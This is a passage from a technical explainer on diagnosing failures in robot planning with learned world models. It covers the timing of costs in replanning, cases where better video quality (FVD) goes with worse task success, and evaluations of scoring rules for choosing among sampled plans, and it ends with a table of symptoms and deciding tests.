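A planner with a good predictor and a sensible cost can still apply the cost at the wrong moment. Suppose a cup is 4 cm from its target and can move 1 cm per action. The planner looks ten actions ahead, but the robot executes only two before planning again. One plan pushes the cup to the target immediately and then holds still. Another waits for six actions and then pushes. Both end with the cup on the target, so a terminal cost gives them the same score. If the planner picks the second, the robot waits for two actions, replans from the same position and may pick a similar plan again.

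Vesessook and Yang found that this mismatch can make a usable model look bad. They fixed the problem on Push-T and TwoRoom by scoring each plan at the end of the executed part. Adding up the cost along the way largely fixed it on a wider set of standard tasks. In the example, the cup is 2 cm from its target after two actions of the first plan and 4 cm away after two actions of the second, so scoring at that point distinguishes the two plans.

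Scoring an earlier step, by contrast, works poorly when the robot has to make a detour. In a deceptive version of TwoRoom with a distant door, the best single-number cost reached only 26.5%, while a method that gave the agent waypoints and a local controller reached 78.8% to 92.7%. Retrieving the nearest recorded example also worked well, so good waypoints may not require much learning. Vesessook and Yang recommend reporting how often the robot replans and which step the cost scores.

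### When better video goes with worse control

Researchers long compared video predictors by how realistic their output looked. In 2023, Tian and colleagues introduced VP² (Video Prediction for Visual Planning), a benchmark that compares them by task success. It supplies the training recordings, the cost functions, the planner and 310 pairs of start scene and goal image across 11 simulated tasks. A new model only has to predict ten frames from two earlier frames and a list of actions. Tian and colleagues tuned the planner with a perfect predictor so that differences in success would come mainly from the video model.

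They trained two video models, FitVid and a variant of SVG, to minimise squared pixel error, then retrained each with an added loss meant to make the images look more realistic. They measured quality partly by Fréchet video distance (FVD), which compares statistics of predicted and real videos, with lower scores being better.

| Task and model | FVD | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Open a slide, SVG variant | 22.5 → 4.9 | 58% → 10% |
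| Push objects, FitVid | 30.7 → 24.3 | 65% → 35% |
| Press a red button, FitVid | 9.0 → 6.8 | 58% → 32% |
| Push an upright block off a desk, FitVid | 20.5 → 7.3 | 50% → 83% |

On the first three tasks, FVD improved while control got much worse. In the slide example, two other image-quality measures became slightly worse, so only FVD was misleading there. On the last task, FVD tracked success well. The relation between FVD and success evidently depends on the task, and a planner's user cannot know in advance whether FVD will track success.

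In one of their examples, the predicted video is crisp, but the slide moves on its own. If the slide opens in every predicted future, any planning cost will give the same score to plans that never touch it and plans that pull it.

Accuracy in embedding space can be misleading in the same way. Singh describes three checkpoints of a reproduced LeWorldModel. Those with higher one-step accuracy succeeded more often on nearby goals, but the least accurate checkpoint planned best for distant goals.

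### Comparing scoring rules on known outcomes

*Beyond Visual Quality* (Yuan, Yuan et al., 2026) tested 17 scoring rules on world action models, which generate a sequence of actions together with a picture of the result. A planner can sample several of these pairs and execute the actions whose picture scores best. The rules included measures of sharpness and image quality, the model's own estimate of success, and ratings from a vision-language model. The researchers used each rule to choose among four samples at every decision, across 24 simulated household tasks. Success rates ranged from 64.3% to 66.8%, compared with 65.9% when the planner drew only one sample.

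These figures can't show whether the rules chose badly or had no useful candidates to choose from. To find out, the researchers reset the simulator to each of 48 decision points in a second experiment and executed the first part of 16 candidates. The same policy then completed each attempt.

| How the candidate was chosen | Success |
|---|---|
| Best real outcome | 79.2% |
| At random | 68.9% |
| Similarity to the current image | 68.8% |
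| Model's own estimate of success | 66.7% |
| Vision-language model's judgement of progress | 66.7% |

Perfect selection would have gained 10.3 points, and none of the rules gained anything. But at 42 of the 48 decisions, the candidates either all succeeded or all failed, so the choice made no difference. If q is the share of successful candidates at a decision, the most that selection can gain over random choice is:

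available gain = (sum of 1 − q over the mixed decisions) / (number of all decisions)

At the six mixed decisions, q averaged 17.7%, which gives 6 × 0.823 / 48, or 10.3 points. Random choice would have produced about one success in the six. Choosing by similarity to the current image produced one, and the other two rules produced none. Six decisions are far too few to show that the rules are worse than chance, but the results give no reason to rely on them.

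A later test executed the complete action sequences for 64 decisions from all phases of the tasks. The best possible choice succeeded 59.4% of the time, and random choice 50.2%. Choosing by the model's own estimate succeeded 51.6% of the time, about 15% of the possible gain over random choice. Breaking ties in the estimate at random reduced this rate to 50.3%.

Ties were common among the vision-language ratings too. In the test with 17 rules, one of these ratings gave all four candidates the same score in 60% of decisions and another did so in 79%, and the planner then took the first candidate. Choosing candidates whose actions differed more did not raise the best possible success rate above that of taking the first few samples. An evaluation of a scoring rule should therefore report the number of mixed decisions, the number of ties, and the results of random and perfect choice.

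Yuan and colleagues could not tell whether the important differences were missing from the predicted pictures or were there but not reflected in the rules' scores. Scoring pictures of the real outcomes would distinguish between these explanations, as it does for embedding-based objectives.

### Symptoms, likely causes and deciding tests

| Symptom | Likely causes | Deciding test |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted cost is low, but the task fails | The cost accepts a wrong outcome, or the prediction was wrong | Compute the cost from a picture of the real result. If it is still low, the cost is at fault; if it is high, the prediction is |
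| Nearby goals work and distant ones fail | The goal lies beyond the planning horizon, or the cost ranks distant scenes badly | Supply a nearby intermediate goal, then try a longer horizon and a steps-to-goal distance |
| The ranking of random plans is good, but the chosen plan is poor | The final candidates are nearly tied | Measure selection regret among the final candidates and compare it with the task's tolerance |
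| The rank correlation is undefined or erratic | Most plans have the same outcome | Count the distinct outcomes and add plans that touch the object |
| A perfect predictor does not help | The cost or the search is at fault | Replace the cost with the true distance, then change the search |
| Success depends heavily on the random starting actions | The search misses good plans | Compute the cost of a known solution and try another way of sampling |
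| The robot keeps putting off the necessary movement | The cost scores a step that the robot never executes | Score the end of the executed part, and check separately on tasks that need a detour |
| Objects move by themselves in a sharp predicted video | The predictor ignores what causes the movement | Compare predicted and real outcomes for actions that never touch the object |
| A new scoring rule barely changes success | The choice rarely matters, or the rule gives tied scores | Count mixed decisions and ties, and compare with random and perfect choice |
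| Scores rise, and so does one kind of failure | The search or the training exploits the score | Label the highest-scoring attempts by type of failure |
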